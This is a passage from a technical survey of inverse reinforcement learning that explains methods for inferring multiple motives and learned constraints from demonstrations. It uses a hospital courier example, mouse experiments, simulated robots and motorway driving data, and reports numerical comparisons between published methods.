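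The choice of α matters most for odd demonstrations. Suppose six members of staff have gone left and three have gone right, and a tenth takes the middle passage. The coffee and mail rewards each give that trip a probability of 0.08, and an untrained new reward gives it 0.25. The probability that the trip starts a new reward is about 26 per cent with α = 1, 63 per cent with α = 5, and 3 per cent with α = 0.1. We can't tell from one trip whether the person has a third motive or took a wrong turn, so the answer depends largely on α. More trips through the middle would make a new reward more plausible for any of these values.

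More data won't always stop a method from splitting one motive into several. On the Reacher robot, whose arm has to bring its fingertip to a target, Mone and colleagues found 12 groups although they had trained only six experts. Each expert bent the elbow sometimes one way and sometimes the other to reach its target. The true reward depends only on the fingertip, but each of the 12 learned rewards also penalised one of the two elbow positions. As a result, their distance from the true reward was 0.71, where 0 is perfect agreement, compared with 0.62 for Ess-InfoGAIL with six motives. When the researchers merged each expert's two rewards by taking the higher of the two, the distance fell to 0.54.

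Mone and colleagues count the finer grouping as an advantage because it lets a user choose the elbow position. That is reasonable if the aim is to control a robot. For someone who wants to know what the experts were trying to achieve, half of the 12 groups are unnecessary, because people with the same aim can act in different ways and grouping by behaviour separates them.

### Motives that change along the way

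The motive can change within a single demonstration, as when a mouse looks for water and then goes home. Inferring its rewards then requires dividing the trip into parts. *Multi-intention Inverse Q-learning for Interpretable Behavior Representation* does this with hierarchical inverse Q-learning, which models the animal as following one of K rewards at each step. A table gives the probabilities of switching between rewards from one step to the next.

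The algorithm is again a form of EM. It uses the actions before and after each step to compute how probable each motive was at that step, updates the table from these probabilities, and refits each reward to the steps that probably belong to it. The refitting is quick because the model can compute differences in long-run value from choice frequencies. If a mouse turns left three times as often as right at a junction, the model assigns turning left a long-run value ln 3, or about 1.1, higher than turning right. Subtracting the value of what comes next leaves linear equations for the rewards.

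The table of probabilities also stops the algorithm from treating each odd action as a change of motive. Suppose the courier's two motives, hurry and quiet, each have a 90 per cent chance of continuing at each step, and she starts in a hurry. If she then makes a turn that is twice as likely under quiet as under hurry, the probability that she is still in a hurry, judging only by her actions so far, falls to 82 per cent. A second such turn lowers it to 61 per cent, and a third to 41 per cent. Dirichlet process models without this persistence often create redundant motives and switch rapidly between them.

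#### Mice in a labyrinth

The researchers applied the method to recordings of 20 mice that moved freely for seven hours through a dark labyrinth with 127 junctions and end points. Ten of the mice were thirsty from restricted water. The researchers fitted one to four rewards to 80 per cent of the trajectories in each group and tested them on the rest. For the thirsty mice, fit to the held-out trajectories improved clearly as the number of rewards increased. The Bayesian information criterion (BIC), which balances fit against the number of parameters, was best with two rewards for each group.

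One of the thirsty mice's two rewards led them straight to the water port. The other, which the researchers called "tired", led them back to the entrance. The water reward dominated early on and gradually gave way to the other, as one would expect of a thirsty animal that has had a drink. The algorithm found this pattern without labels.

The mice with free access to water had an "exploring" reward and a "tired" one. Exploring was more likely to end at the next step than to continue, so a bout lasted less than two steps on average. That is very short for an aim, and it may partly reflect the random movements of animals with no strong reason to go anywhere.

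The method also predicted the mice's behavior better than an earlier model, dynamic IRL, in which the reward changes smoothly. The researchers concluded that motives probably switch in steps. But in a simulated test, the method beat dynamic IRL even when both used a single reward, so some of its advantage may come from the way it fits rewards.

#### Choosing between two spouts

In another experiment, nine thirsty mice chose repeatedly between two spouts, only one of which gave water. Once a mouse was choosing correctly three-quarters of the time, the water moved to the other spout. Across 64 sessions, models with several rewards predicted choices substantially better than a model with one. Two and three rewards were both reasonable according to BIC, and the researchers chose three because that model was easier to interpret biologically.

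Under "exploitation", mice stayed with a spout that had just given water and left one that hadn't, and were correct 86 per cent of the time. Under "disengaged", they stayed after a success but chose at random after an error, and were correct 64 per cent of the time. Under "exploration", they switched spouts regardless of the outcome, and were correct 56 per cent of the time.

These look more like strategies than aims, since a thirsty mouse presumably wants water throughout. Random choice after an error could also come from a lapse in attention, which would lower β in the maximum entropy model without changing the reward. Researchers who fit a model in which only the reward can change will mistake such a lapse for a new motive.

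#### Adding a memory

A table of switching probabilities has no memory beyond the current motive, so it can't represent thirst or fatigue that builds up gradually. Sheng and colleagues replace the table with a recurrent neural network, which reads the trajectory step by step and keeps a running summary. They tested their model in a simulated world where a traveller becomes more likely to give up each time it hits a barrier. The model recovered the "give up" motive with an error of 5.60, against 6.74 for a single reward. They state that it also had the lowest error for the "reach the goal" motive, but in their results its error was 2.40, against 2.06 for the best single reward.

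They then fitted the model to data from the thirsty mice in the labyrinth and to recordings of people operating a robot arm remotely. The table below shows their results on held-out data, converted into the typical probability (the geometric mean) that the model gave to the action taken.

| Number of rewards | Mice in the labyrinth | People operating a robot arm |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 42% | 8% |
| 2 | 47% | 16% |
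| 3 | 52% | 24% |
| 4 | 56% | 31% |
| 5 | 58% | 38% |
| 6 | 59% | 44% |

Sheng and colleagues settled on three rewards for the mice: seeking water, going home and exploring. They argue that the fit levels off from four rewards onward, although it keeps rising slowly up to six. The earlier study had found two rewards for the same animals, and called "tired" what Sheng and colleagues call "home". The studies divided the recordings differently and used different criteria, so their results don't directly contradict each other, but they do show that both the number of motives and their names depend partly on the researcher.

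For the robot arm, they chose four rewards, which matched approaching or leaving an object, grasping it, carrying it and making small adjustments. With five or more, the fit kept improving, but the segments became very short and hard to name, and some of the new "motives" were brief movements of the gripper. Even the four named rewards may correspond to stages of one plan to move an object. As with the courier's bag, a single reward might explain several of them if the state recorded whether the gripper was holding an object.

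The gains in the table probably overstate the improvement in prediction. In these experiments, the network that chooses the active motive receives the current action as input, so it chooses the reward using the same action that the reward is meant to explain. At the extreme, four rewards that each favour one of the mouse's four possible actions could fit almost perfectly without describing any motive. Only models with several rewards can benefit from this, because with a single reward there is nothing to choose. For the mice, penalties on rapid switching limit this shortcut, but the researchers set those penalties to zero for the robot arm, where the fit improved most. A fairer test would choose the motive from earlier steps only. Hierarchical inverse Q-learning does this with a table of switching probabilities, in which the chance of each motive depends only on the previous motive.

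#### Students and patients

Human data from outside the laboratory also support using several rewards. *A Generalized Apprenticeship Learning Framework for Modeling Heterogeneous Student Pedagogical Strategies* (2024) notes that most earlier methods with several rewards, including one that sorted students by their learning decisions, could handle only discrete states. Islam combined EM with a method for continuous states and applied it to 53 demonstrations from students using a probability tutor. The combined method predicted the students' decisions better than the other imitation methods he tried and two policies from deep reinforcement learning. A further version, which lets the reward change within a trajectory, outperformed all the methods it was compared with on one educational dataset and three sets of clinical records.

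These results show that allowing for several rewards helps predict what students and clinicians do, but they are weaker evidence about motives. A doctor who changes a patient's treatment halfway through may have a new aim, or may have noticed something that isn't in the record.

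## The case for a simple reward with learned constraints

A courier who only wants to save time may still take a long route because the short one is closed to her. In such cases, Scobee and Sastry would expect a reward for saving time, plus a list of closed routes, to describe her behaviour more succinctly than a reward that has to account for all of it alone.

Anwar, Malik and colleagues (2020), in *Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, observe that most tasks have the form "do this while not doing these other things". The goal is usually easy to write down as a reward, but the things to avoid are hard to list because people follow many rules that nobody has spelled out, so it makes sense to learn those from demonstrations. The learner doesn't need to know why a rule exists. In their example, a real environment has two bridges with a lion on the lower one, but the simulator leaves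 out the lion. An agent trained in the simulator takes the lower bridge because it is shorter. If the agent also sees an expert take the longer route over the upper bridge, it can learn to avoid the lower one without knowing about the lion.

None of these researchers measured succinctness. If the closed ward were the hospital's only rule, a composite reward would need just one extra weight to describe it, so how much constraints shorten the description depends on how simple the rest of the reward can stay. Safety is a more direct argument for constraints. Scobee and Sastry point out that forbidding a car to hit pedestrians is more natural than penalizing it for each collision.

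### A shorter route that nobody took

Suppose the courier walks for eight minutes when a six-minute route exists. If she wants to save time and knows the building, something must have ruled the six-minute route out. Chou, Berenson and Ozay (2018), in *Learning Constraints from Demonstrations*, built an algorithm for robots on this reasoning. It needs safe demonstrations, the cost that each demonstrator was trying to minimise, and the constraints that are already known, such as the limits of the motors. It then works as follows:

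1. For each demonstration, sample other trajectories that reach the same goal at a lower cost and obey all the known constraints. Each of them must break an unknown constraint, or the demonstrator would have preferred it.
2. Divide the space into cells and mark every cell that a demonstration passes through as safe.
3. Label the remaining cells safe or unsafe, so that each of the cheaper trajectories passes through at least one unsafe cell.

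A demonstration shows that every cell on its path is safe, but a higher-reward trajectory that the demonstrator didn't take shows only that at least one of its cells is unsafe. If the six-minute route crosses the ward and a storeroom, and the courier has entered neither, at least one of them must be closed, but we can't tell which from her trip. If she later walks through the storeroom on another errand, the ward must be the closed one.

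This reasoning requires a near-optimal demonstrator. Chou and colleagues allow for some suboptimality, which weakens the conclusions. If the courier's trips may take up to 10 per cent longer than the best permitted route, an eight-minute trip shows only that routes shorter than about 7.3 minutes are closed.

If a learner represents a constraint as a penalty inside an unknown cost function, it can't tell whether the demonstrator took a detour to avoid the penalty or because the detour was better in some other way. The constraint is then hard to carry over to a task with a different cost, so the researchers took the cost as given.

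Many different labellings can usually explain the same trips, and Scobee and Sastry object that the method has no principled way to rank them. Their method ranks constraints by probability, which also allows for couriers who sometimes take a longer route for no reason.

### The most likely constraint

Scobee and Sastry start from the maximum entropy model and add a set of constraints, C. Trajectories that break C have zero probability, as before, and any other trajectory has the probability

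P(τ | C) = exp(R(τ)) / Z(C)

where Z(C) is the sum of exp(R) over the trajectories that C allows. For N independent demonstrations that all obey C, these probabilities multiply to

P(demonstrations | C) = exp(R(τ₁) + … + R(τ_N)) / Z(C)ᴺ

and if any demonstration breaks C, the result is zero. The nominal reward is fixed, so the numerator is the same for every C. A constraint can therefore make the demonstrations more probable only by shrinking Z(C). If p(C) is the probability that a trip breaks C when no constraint is in force, and Z is the sum over all trajectories, then

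Z(C) = Z × (1 − p(C))

If all constraints are equally plausible to begin with, the most likely one is the constraint with the largest p(C) that no demonstration breaks. It rules out as much of the probability the model assigns to behavior as possible without ruling out any demonstration.

On another errand, the courier has three routes, which take two, three and four minutes. With a reward of −1 per minute, their total rewards are −2, −3 and −4. The exponentials of these totals are 0.135, 0.050 and 0.018, which add up to 0.203. She took the three-minute route on all ten logged trips.

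| Closed routes | Probability of the three-minute route | Probability of ten such trips |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.245 | less than 1 in a million |
| Two-minute | 0.731 | 0.044 |
| Four-minute | 0.269 | about 2 in a million |
| Both | 1 | 1 |

Closing the two-minute route removes 67 per cent of the probability in the unconstrained model, while closing the four-minute route removes 9 per cent. The lack of trips on the fast route is therefore much stronger evidence of a rule than the lack of trips on the slow one, which she had little reason to take anyway.

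Forbidding everything that nobody did always gives the highest likelihood, as in the last row of the table, so a method that maximises likelihood over all possible constraints will forbid everything except the demonstrated paths. One remedy is to choose from a prepared list of plausible constraints. Another is to penalise large sets of constraints, but the number of possible sets grows exponentially with the number of states, actions and features. Scobee and Sastry instead consider only minimal constraints, each of which forbids a single state, action or feature, and add them one at a time.

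### Adding one constraint at a time

The algorithm begins with no constraints and repeats these steps:

1. Compute how the demonstrator would behave under the nominal reward and the constraints found so far.
2. For every state, action and feature, compute the probability that a trip includes it at least once. Ziebart and colleagues' algorithm computes the expected number of visits, so Scobee and Sastry changed it to count each trip only once.
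3. Discard every candidate that appears in a demonstration, and pick the most probable one that remains.
4. If forbidding it improves the fit by more than a chosen threshold, add it to the constraints and return to step 1. Otherwise, stop.

Picking the best constraint in each round doesn't always produce the best set. Scobee and Sastry proved that after i rounds, the chosen constraints remove at least 1 − ((i − 1)/i)ⁱ times as much probability as the best set of i constraints would. This fraction is 75 per cent for two constraints and 70 per cent for three, and it never falls below 63 per cent. The bound doesn't guarantee that the chosen constraints are the true ones, only that they remove this much probability.

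The algorithm measures fit by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the demonstrations and the model's predictions:

D = Σ P_D(τ) ln(P_D(τ) / P(τ | C))

where P_D(τ) is the share of the demonstrations that follow τ. It is zero when the two distributions match exactly. Scobee and Sastry prefer it to the likelihood as a stopping rule because the likelihood of a set of demonstrations changes with the size of the set, and the divergence depends only on the shares.

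On the courier's errand, the divergence is 1.41 without constraints. Closing the two-minute route reduces it to 0.31, and closing the four-minute route as well reduces it to zero. The algorithm would stop after the first closure if the threshold were 0.5, but would close both routes at the threshold of 0.1 that Scobee and Sastry used in their main results.

It would also close both after a single trip, because the divergence does not depend on the number of trips. One trip is very weak evidence against the four-minute route. If only the two-minute route were closed, the courier would still choose the three-minute route 73 per cent of the time. Ten trips give much stronger evidence, because she would then have only a 4 per cent chance of avoiding the four-minute route every time.

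The algorithm can find a constraint only if every demonstration obeys it. If one courier in a thousand walks through the closed ward, the algorithm cannot infer that the ward is closed.

### Grid squares and volunteers

Scobee and Sastry first tried the algorithm on a 9-by-9 grid, where a simulated traveller had to get from the bottom-left corner to the bottom-right. It could move to any neighbouring square, including diagonally, and its reward was minus the distance travelled. The true environment forbade some squares, some actions and one of two coloured features. From 100 demonstrations, the algorithm recovered constraints of all three kinds, and they agreed with the true ones.

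The algorithm didn't find all of the true constraints. It missed one that forbade diagonal moves up and to the left, which lead away from the goal. A traveller would hardly ever make such a move even if it were allowed, so its absence from the demonstrations was little evidence that it was forbidden. This matters little for predicting the same trip, but an agent with a different goal might well move up and to the left, and the learned constraints wouldn't stop it.

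The researchers then varied the threshold and the number of demonstrations. The method inferred more false constraints when the threshold was lower or there were fewer demonstrations. With fewer than ten demonstrations and a very low threshold, the predictions matched the demonstrations almost perfectly, but many of the constraints were false. When there are only a few demonstrations, a close fit is therefore poor evidence that the constraints are right.

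The other test used recordings of 16 volunteers walking across a room with an obstacle on the floor. The researchers divided the floor into one-foot squares and allowed the algorithm to learn only which squares were forbidden. It correctly inferred an obstacle in the middle of the room. It marked only some of the squares that the obstacle covered, but with those forbidden, the model predicted that people would rarely enter the others. It also marked three squares where there was no obstacle. A lower threshold might have added the missing squares, but it could also have added more false ones.

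### Learning constraints with a neural network

The greedy algorithm checks states and actions one at a time, which is impossible for a robot whose state consists of a hundred continuous measurements. It also needs to know the transition probabilities. Anwar and colleagues removed both requirements by training a neural network, ζ, to judge whether a state and action are allowed. Its output lies between 0 (forbidden) and 1 (allowed), and its judgement of a whole trajectory is the product of its outputs at each step:

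ζ(τ) = ζ(s₀, a₀) × ζ(s₁, a₁) × …

A trajectory's score is the product of its step scores, so ten steps that each score 0.99 give about 0.90. If one of those steps is forbidden and scores 0.01 instead, the trajectory's score falls to about 0.01.

Training alternates between a policy and the network:

1. Train a policy to earn as much nominal reward as possible while keeping the expected cost, 1 − ζ(τ), within a budget close to zero. A Lagrange multiplier sets the price of violations, as in ordinary constrained reinforcement learning.
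2. Run the policy and record its trajectories.
3. Change the network's parameters in the direction

 average of ∇ log ζ(τ) over the demonstrations − average of ∇ log ζ(τ) over the policy's trajectories

4. Return to step 1 with the new network.

Step 3 raises ζ for actions the experts take more often than the policy does, and lowers it for actions the policy takes more often. Suppose the policy sends couriers through the ward to save time, but the human couriers never go there. The network's output for the ward falls, the next policy has to avoid the ward, and the process repeats until the policy behaves like the human couriers.

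Like the greedy algorithm, the network can overfit by forbidding everything missing from the demonstrations. Anwar and colleagues therefore added a penalty that grows as ζ(τ) falls below 1, which favours the fewest constraints that explain the data. Because training a policy is slow, they updated the network several times before retraining the policy. They reweighted the old trajectories to correct for the network's changes, and stopped updating when those trajectories were no longer representative. Both measures proved important in tests on one simulated robot.

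#### Cheating on a racetrack and running backwards

One test environment was a small racetrack where an agent was supposed to drive laps and received a reward of 3 whenever it moved onto a tile with a dollar sign. The best policy under this reward is to move back and forth over one such tile, which earns more than driving laps. From a single demonstration of proper laps, the learner inferred a constraint that blocked this loophole, so it drove laps even though the reward was still badly designed.

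The other tests used two standard simulated robots, HalfCheetah and Ant, which earn rewards for covering distance. The region more than three units behind the starting point was off limits. Running backwards is easier for these robots than running forwards, so a robot that had learned only from the reward kept entering that region. With 10 demonstrations for HalfCheetah and 45 for Ant, the new method matched the expert's reward in the constrained environment.

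A competing method, which the researchers called GAIL-Constraint, did too. It builds on generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL), where a network learns to distinguish the learner's behaviour from the expert's, and the learner is rewarded when the network classifies its behaviour as the expert's. GAIL-Constraint adds log ζ(s, a) to the nominal reward, which makes it a form of reward correction. A simpler classifier, trained once to separate the expert's trajectories from those of an unconstrained agent, did much worse.

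#### Giving the constraint to a different robot

The methods produced different results when Anwar and colleagues transferred the constraints learned with Ant to two other robots: a version of Ant with two legs disabled, and Point, a simple robot rewarded for moving in a circle. Each robot learned to earn its own reward under the transferred constraint. Only the robots with constraints from the new method reached expert performance. Those with constraints from GAIL-Constraint or the simple classifier never entered the closed region, but they earned even less than robots that ignored the constraint, probably because their constraints were far too restrictive.

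This is good evidence that a learned constraint can still work after a change of body or goal. But the closed region stayed in the same place, so the test doesn't show what happens in new surroundings. For Point, which shares few measurements with Ant, the researchers also had to relearn the constraint from position alone, which built in the assumption that the rule was about location.

The comparison may also have been unfair to GAIL-Constraint. Its network was trained as a term in a reward, where an output of 0.5 is a mild penalty of about 0.7 per step. The transfer test used the same network as a constraint with a budget near zero, where an output of 0.5 amounts to a prohibition. The researchers didn't report results for transferring the log ζ term as part of a reward.

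### Rules that people sometimes break

Hard constraints fail when demonstrators occasionally do what a rule discourages. They are also unsuitable for environments with a lot of randomness, where nobody can reduce the chance of a violation to zero. Gaurav, Rezaee and colleagues (2022), in *Learning Soft Constraints from Constrained Expert Demonstrations*, developed a method for soft constraints, which hold only on average. It keeps a collection of policies and alternates between two steps:

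1. Find the policy with the highest nominal reward whose expected cost is within the budget, and add it to the collection.
2. Choose a new cost function that makes the cheapest policy in the collection as costly as possible, while keeping the experts' average cost within the budget.

Suppose couriers take the six-minute route through the ward on a quarter of their trips and the eight-minute corridor on the rest, and the budget is 0.25. With no costs yet, step 1 returns the policy "always take the ward". Step 2 raises the cost of the ward to 1 per pass, where the couriers' average cost per trip reaches the budget. The fastest permitted policy is then the same mixture of routes that the couriers use. A method for hard constraints couldn't have restricted the ward at all, because the demonstrations include trips through it.

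Gaurav and colleagues proved that these steps lead to the expert's behaviour if there are finitely many policies and no other policy earns the same total reward as the expert's. The proof relies on the fact that a cost proportional to the reward always rules out the policies found so far, since they all earn more than the expert. It doesn't show that the learned constraint is the true one. For a courier, a cost proportional to the reward would be a rule against being too quick, which matches her behaviour but isn't a rule anyone has.

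The researchers ran a simpler version. In step 2, it raises the average cost of a mixture of the collected policies, with more weight on those that least resemble the expert, and so loses the guarantee. It also adds a penalty proportional to how far the experts' cost exceeds the budget, at a rate fixed in advance, instead of using Lagrange multipliers, which made training oscillate in a small test.

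#### Accurate constraints and accurate behaviour

The researchers compared their method with GAIL-Constraint and with Anwar and colleagues' method in six simulated environments where they knew the true constraint. Constraint error is the mean squared difference between the learned and true costs. Behaviour distance measures how much the learner's visits to states and actions differ from the expert's. Lower is better for both, and behaviour distances can be compared only within a row.

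| Environment | Constraint error: GAIL-Constraint | Anwar | Gaurav | Behaviour distance: GAIL-Constraint | Anwar | Gaurav |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grid A | 0.31 | 0.11 | 0.08 | 1.76 | 1.73 | 0.36 |
| Grid B | 0.25 | 0.21 | 0.04 | 1.29 | 2.15 | 1.26 |
| Pole balancing, keep right | 0.12 | 0.21 | 0.02 | 1.80 | 12.32 | 1.63 |
| Pole balancing, keep to the middle | 0.25 | 0.27 | 0.08 | 7.23 | 13.21 | 3.04 |
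| Ant | 0.17 | 0.41 | 0.07 | 8.02 | 9.50 | 6.84 |
| HalfCheetah | 0.20 | 0.35 | 0.05 | 14.38 | 7.50 | 10.16 |

Gaurav and colleagues' method had the lowest constraint error in every environment tested. They concede that Anwar and colleagues' method may need more careful tuning for each environment than they gave it, and that its inventors had tested it only on simple constraints.

On HalfCheetah, Anwar and colleagues' method imitated the expert's behaviour best even though its constraint error was seven times as large. The result varied a lot across the five training runs, so it may be partly luck. Gaurav and colleagues attribute the result to the policy trained under the more accurate constraint being further from optimal. Either way, researchers can't judge a learned constraint only by how well the resulting agent imitates the expert.

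When the traveller in Grid A slipped in a random direction on 10 per cent of its moves, the constraint error fell from 0.08 to 0.02, because the slips took it across more of the grid and gave the learner more squares to compare. With slips on half of all moves, the demonstrations became noisy and the error rose back to 0.08.

The budget is hard to choose because the network that represents the cost can't output more than 1. Without that cap, any budget would work in theory, because doubling both the cost and the budget leaves the constraint unchanged. The capped network can't always raise its costs enough to match a larger budget. When the researchers raised the budget in the two grids, the network assigned high costs to more squares than it should have. They had to search for a suitable budget in several of the other environments.

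#### Following distances on a motorway

Gaurav and colleagues also used about 100 recorded trajectories from German motorways to learn a constraint on the distance to the car in front. With all three methods, the required gap grew with speed. At 72 km/h it was roughly 60 to 80 metres, measured between the centres of the cars. Near 144 km/h it was 125 to 150 metres with Gaurav and colleagues' method and 160 to 180 metres with the other two.

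Nobody knows the true constraint for these drivers, so the researchers could only check whether the results were plausible. Their method forbade fewer of the situations the drivers had been in than the other methods did, and every other method also forbade some very large gaps. The network's only inputs were the speed and the gap, so the researchers had chosen which variables the constraint could depend on, and the data determined only how it depended on them.

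### How sure can the learner be?

Most of these methods return a single constraint, however few demonstrations they are given. A Bayesian method instead starts with a prior probability for each possible constraint and multiplies it by the likelihood of the demonstrations. Suppose that each of the two untried routes on the courier's errand has a prior probability of one half of being closed, independently of the other. After one trip along the three-minute route, the probability of being closed rises to 77 per cent for the two-minute route but only 57 per cent for the four-minute route. After ten such trips, the probabilities are over 99.9 per cent and 96 per cent respectively. The greedy algorithm with a threshold of 0.1 would have marked both routes as closed after either one trip or ten.

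With continuous states, the exact probabilities cannot be computed, so earlier Bayesian methods approximate them and return the average constraint. In *Confidence Aware Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, Subramanian, Liu and colleagues (2024) argue that this average may not be strict enough. In their method, the user chooses a confidence level, such as 90 per cent, and the learner looks for a constraint that is at least as strict as the true one with that probability.

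A neural network compares a trajectory with each demonstration and produces two totals, which act as counts of the evidence for and against the trajectory being acceptable. The totals define a beta distribution, a standard way to describe uncertainty about a proportion. If four pieces of evidence favour a trajectory and none count against it, its average score is 0.83, but we can be 90 per cent confident only that its score is above 0.63. With 99 pieces in favour and none against, the two figures are 0.99 and 0.98. The learner uses the lower figure, so it becomes less cautious as demonstrations accumulate.

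Subramanian and colleagues tested the method on five simulated robots with a confidence level of 70 per cent. The share of runs that broke the true constraint was below 30 per cent on all but one, an environment that is also difficult for other methods. This supports the method only indirectly, because the confidence level refers to the chance that the learned constraint is strict enough, not to the share of runs with a violation.

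On a simulated walking robot, a higher confidence level led to fewer constraint violations and less reward. At a fixed level of 80 per cent, the robot earned more reward as the number of demonstrations rose from 100 to 200 and 300. If the policy earns too little at the required confidence, the user can either collect more demonstrations, which may let the learner relax the constraint safely, or accept a lower confidence level.

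Learned constraints can also be used in other safety tools. *Learning Neural Control Barrier Functions from Expert Demonstrations using Inverse Constraint Learning* (2025) applies the approach to control barrier functions, which controllers use to keep a system within a safe set of states. The constraint is a classifier that separates the states visited by the expert from those visited by a policy trained on the known reward. Because the policy provides the contrasting examples, nobody has to record unsafe behaviour.

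### Where the simple reward comes from

The main objection to these methods is that they all need the nominal reward. If that reward leaves out something the demonstrator cares about, the learner will infer a rule where she has only a preference. Suppose that all three routes on the errand are open, but the courier dislikes the two-minute route as much as three extra minutes of walking. She will then take it on 9 per cent of her trips, so there is a 39 per cent chance that she won't take it in ten trips. If the nominal reward counts only minutes, the greedy algorithm will infer from a log of ten trips without the route that it is closed.

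Scobee and Sastry answer that the nominal reward can itself be learned from behaviour without the constraint. In their study with the 16 volunteers, before inferring the obstacle, they applied maximum entropy IRL to recordings of people crossing the same space while it was empty. This produced a reward based on distance, and the algorithm then looked for constraints that would explain how the later paths differed. A hospital could learn its couriers' reward the same way, from trips made before the ward closed.

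This works well when a rule is new and researchers have records from before it came into force. It assumes that the demonstrators' aims have stayed the same since then, which is reasonable for people walking across a room but less so for couriers whose workload has changed. It also finds only the constraints added since the earlier period. If couriers were already keeping out of the operating theatres, the learner would treat this as part of what they want. Some rules are too old for this method, since nobody has recordings of today's motorway drivers from before speed limits and lane markings.

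Without such records, the researcher has to write the reward by hand. Anwar and colleagues defend this by arguing that the main task is often easy to state, and that ordinary IRL also makes assumptions about the task through the penalties it uses to choose between rewards. A nominal reward at least makes the assumption visible, so others can dispute it. This defence is convincing for a robot that has to cover distance, because an engineer chose its task. It is weaker for people, because their main aim may be what the researcher wants to find out.

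Learning the reward and the constraints together would remove the need for the assumption, but Gaurav and colleagues note that many combinations of the two produce the same trajectories. They leave the problem of choosing among these combinations to future work, as do Subramanian and colleagues. Gaurav and colleagues also expect that if the demonstrations are poor rather than constrained, their method will infer constraints that don't exist, under which the poor behaviour is the best available.

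## The case for shared rules and separate aims

Many combinations of reward and constraint can explain one person's behaviour, but observing people with different goals can narrow them down. Couriers, cleaners and porters have different errands in the hospital. If they all avoid the children's ward, even when the shortest route runs through it, a shared rule is a better explanation than a coincidence of individual preferences. *Learning Shared Safety Constraints from Multi-task Demonstrations* (Kim, Swamy and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a kitchen, where making toast and washing up are different tasks but nobody should break a plate during either. Chou and colleagues had earlier posed the problem for cars, which must all avoid the scene of an accident wherever they are going.

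Methods built on this idea give each person or task a separate reward and apply one constraint to all of them. Shah and colleagues hope to use theirs in cancer care, where patients share treatment guidelines and toxicity limits, but some want to live as long as possible and others put quality of life first.

### A game between a policy and a constraint

Kim and colleagues assume that the reward for each task is known, and they set up their method as a game between two algorithms, a policy player and a constraint player. With a single task, it works as follows:

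1. The policy player finds the policy with the highest reward whose expected cost, under the current constraint, is no higher than the expert's.
2. The constraint player picks the constraint that penalises the policies found so far most heavily compared with the expert. If J(π, c) is the expected total cost of policy π under constraint c, it maximises the sum of J(πⱼ, c) − J(E, c) over all earlier policies πⱼ, minus a term that keeps the choice stable between rounds.
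3. The players repeat both steps for a set number of rounds, and the researcher keeps the constraint that does best on held-out data.

Kim and colleagues proved that if the true constraint is among the candidates, enough rounds will produce a constraint under which the best policy earns at least as much reward as the expert and violates the true constraint hardly more than the expert does. This guarantee is of little use unless the expert is safe, but the expert needn't be optimal.

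Unfortunately, a constraint that forbids everything the expert didn't do also has this property, and learning from a single task tends to produce such a constraint. Many learning algorithms keep the policy slightly random, so it sometimes visits every place it can reach. The constraint player then gains by forbidding every place the expert never visited.

In the version the researchers ran, the constraint is a neural network with outputs between 0 and 1. They train it towards 1 on the states the policy visits and towards −1 on the states the expert visits. If the policy visits a state L times per trip and the expert visits it E times, the best-fitting output is (L − E) / (L + E), or 0 if that is negative.

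Suppose the courier always takes the main corridor on her usual errand. A maximum entropy policy whose reward depends only on travel time usually goes through the ward instead. On a second errand, she collects linen from the basement, so she and the policy both go there every time.

| Place | Visits by policy / courier, first errand | Learned cost | Visits by policy / courier, both errands | Learned cost |
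|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ward | 0.84 / 0 | 1 | 0.84 / 0 | 1 |
| Corridor | 0.11 / 1 | 0 | 0.11 / 1 | 0 |
| Basement | 0.04 / 0 | 1 | 1.04 / 1 | 0.02 |

After the first errand, the network marks the basement and the ward as equally off-limits, although the policy rarely entered the basement. After the linen errand, the basement is no longer off-limits, but the ward still is.

The method for several tasks learns a separate policy for each task and a single constraint from all the tasks' data. In theory, the constraint player can choose only constraints that the experts satisfy on every task. Each task has its own Lagrange multiplier, so the penalty for a violation can be higher on errands where going through the ward would earn more reward. Ordinary IRL on the pooled data can't adjust the penalty for each task, and Kim and colleagues give this as the reason it isn't sufficient for their problem.

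### Ten goals in one maze

Kim and colleagues first tested their method on single tasks in which Ant, the simulated four-legged robot, had to obey either a speed limit or a boundary line. When they allowed the constraint to depend only on speed or only on position, the method recovered the true limit almost exactly, with errors of 0.006 for speed and 0.000 for position. Their own adaptation of Chou and colleagues' method had errors of 0.246 and 0.311. They had replaced the original's sampling of trajectories, which is infeasible for tasks of over 1,000 steps, with a search over policies, so the comparison is weak evidence of how the original performs on the smaller problems it was designed for.

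They then tested several tasks in a maze where Ant could walk through the walls, but each step inside a wall counted as one violation. Each expert started from one of two places and headed for one of ten goals. With data from all ten goals, the learned policies matched the experts' rewards and violations after one round, and further rounds approximately recovered the walls.

A network trained on one goal inferred nonexistent walls that would have blocked the way to more than half of the other goals. Training ten networks separately and combining their outputs, by average or maximum, didn't work either. So the improvement came from fitting one constraint to all the tasks at once, not just from having more data. But the learner had demonstrations for all ten goals, so the experiment didn't test whether it would avoid the walls on the way to an eleventh.

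### Learning the aims as well

The game requires a known reward for every task, but a hospital log rarely records what each person was trying to do. Kim and colleagues describe a method by David Lindner and others that does not need these rewards. It treats all unseen behaviour as unsafe and only lets the learner mix the demonstrated trajectories. The learner is safe but may do very badly on a new task.

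Shah and colleagues instead learn the rewards and the constraints together, with Multi-Objective Constraint Inference (MOCI). The method assumes that there are several types of people, each with its own weights on a shared set of features, and that everyone avoids the same forbidden states. Within each type, the probability of a trajectory follows Scobee and Sastry's formula.

The algorithm sorts the trajectories and refits the rewards by expectation maximisation, and it also searches for constraints in each round. It forbids the unvisited state that, once forbidden, most increases the likelihood of all the demonstrations together, and it continues until the gain per trajectory falls below a threshold.

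Forbidding a state raises the likelihood only if at least one type would otherwise have gone there. A state that no type wants to visit is therefore unlikely to be marked as forbidden, however many people avoid it.

The test world was a small grid of grass, rocks, water and plain ground, with water off limits. The 20 unlabelled paths came from two simulated travellers, ten from one who likes grass and ten from one who likes rocks. MOCI found the forbidden water and recovered both preferences, but it also marked as forbidden some dry squares that neither traveller had visited. It gave water a negative weight for both travellers, matching their true rewards. Because both disliked water and were also barred from it, the test can't show whether MOCI would distinguish a rule from a shared dislike.

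On a grid of 25 squares, MOCI's constraint error was 0.027, or less than one wrong square per run on average. The error was 0.25 for a successor to Scobee and Sastry's method and 0.36 for the neural method of Anwar and colleagues. MOCI took about 2.4 times as long as the successor method and a thirteenth as long as the neural method. Both competitors assume a known reward and a single type of demonstrator, so the mixed data put them at a disadvantage.

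A further experiment makes it doubtful that separate aims explain MOCI's lead. Shah and colleagues ran MOCI on 50 mixed datasets, once with two types and once with one.

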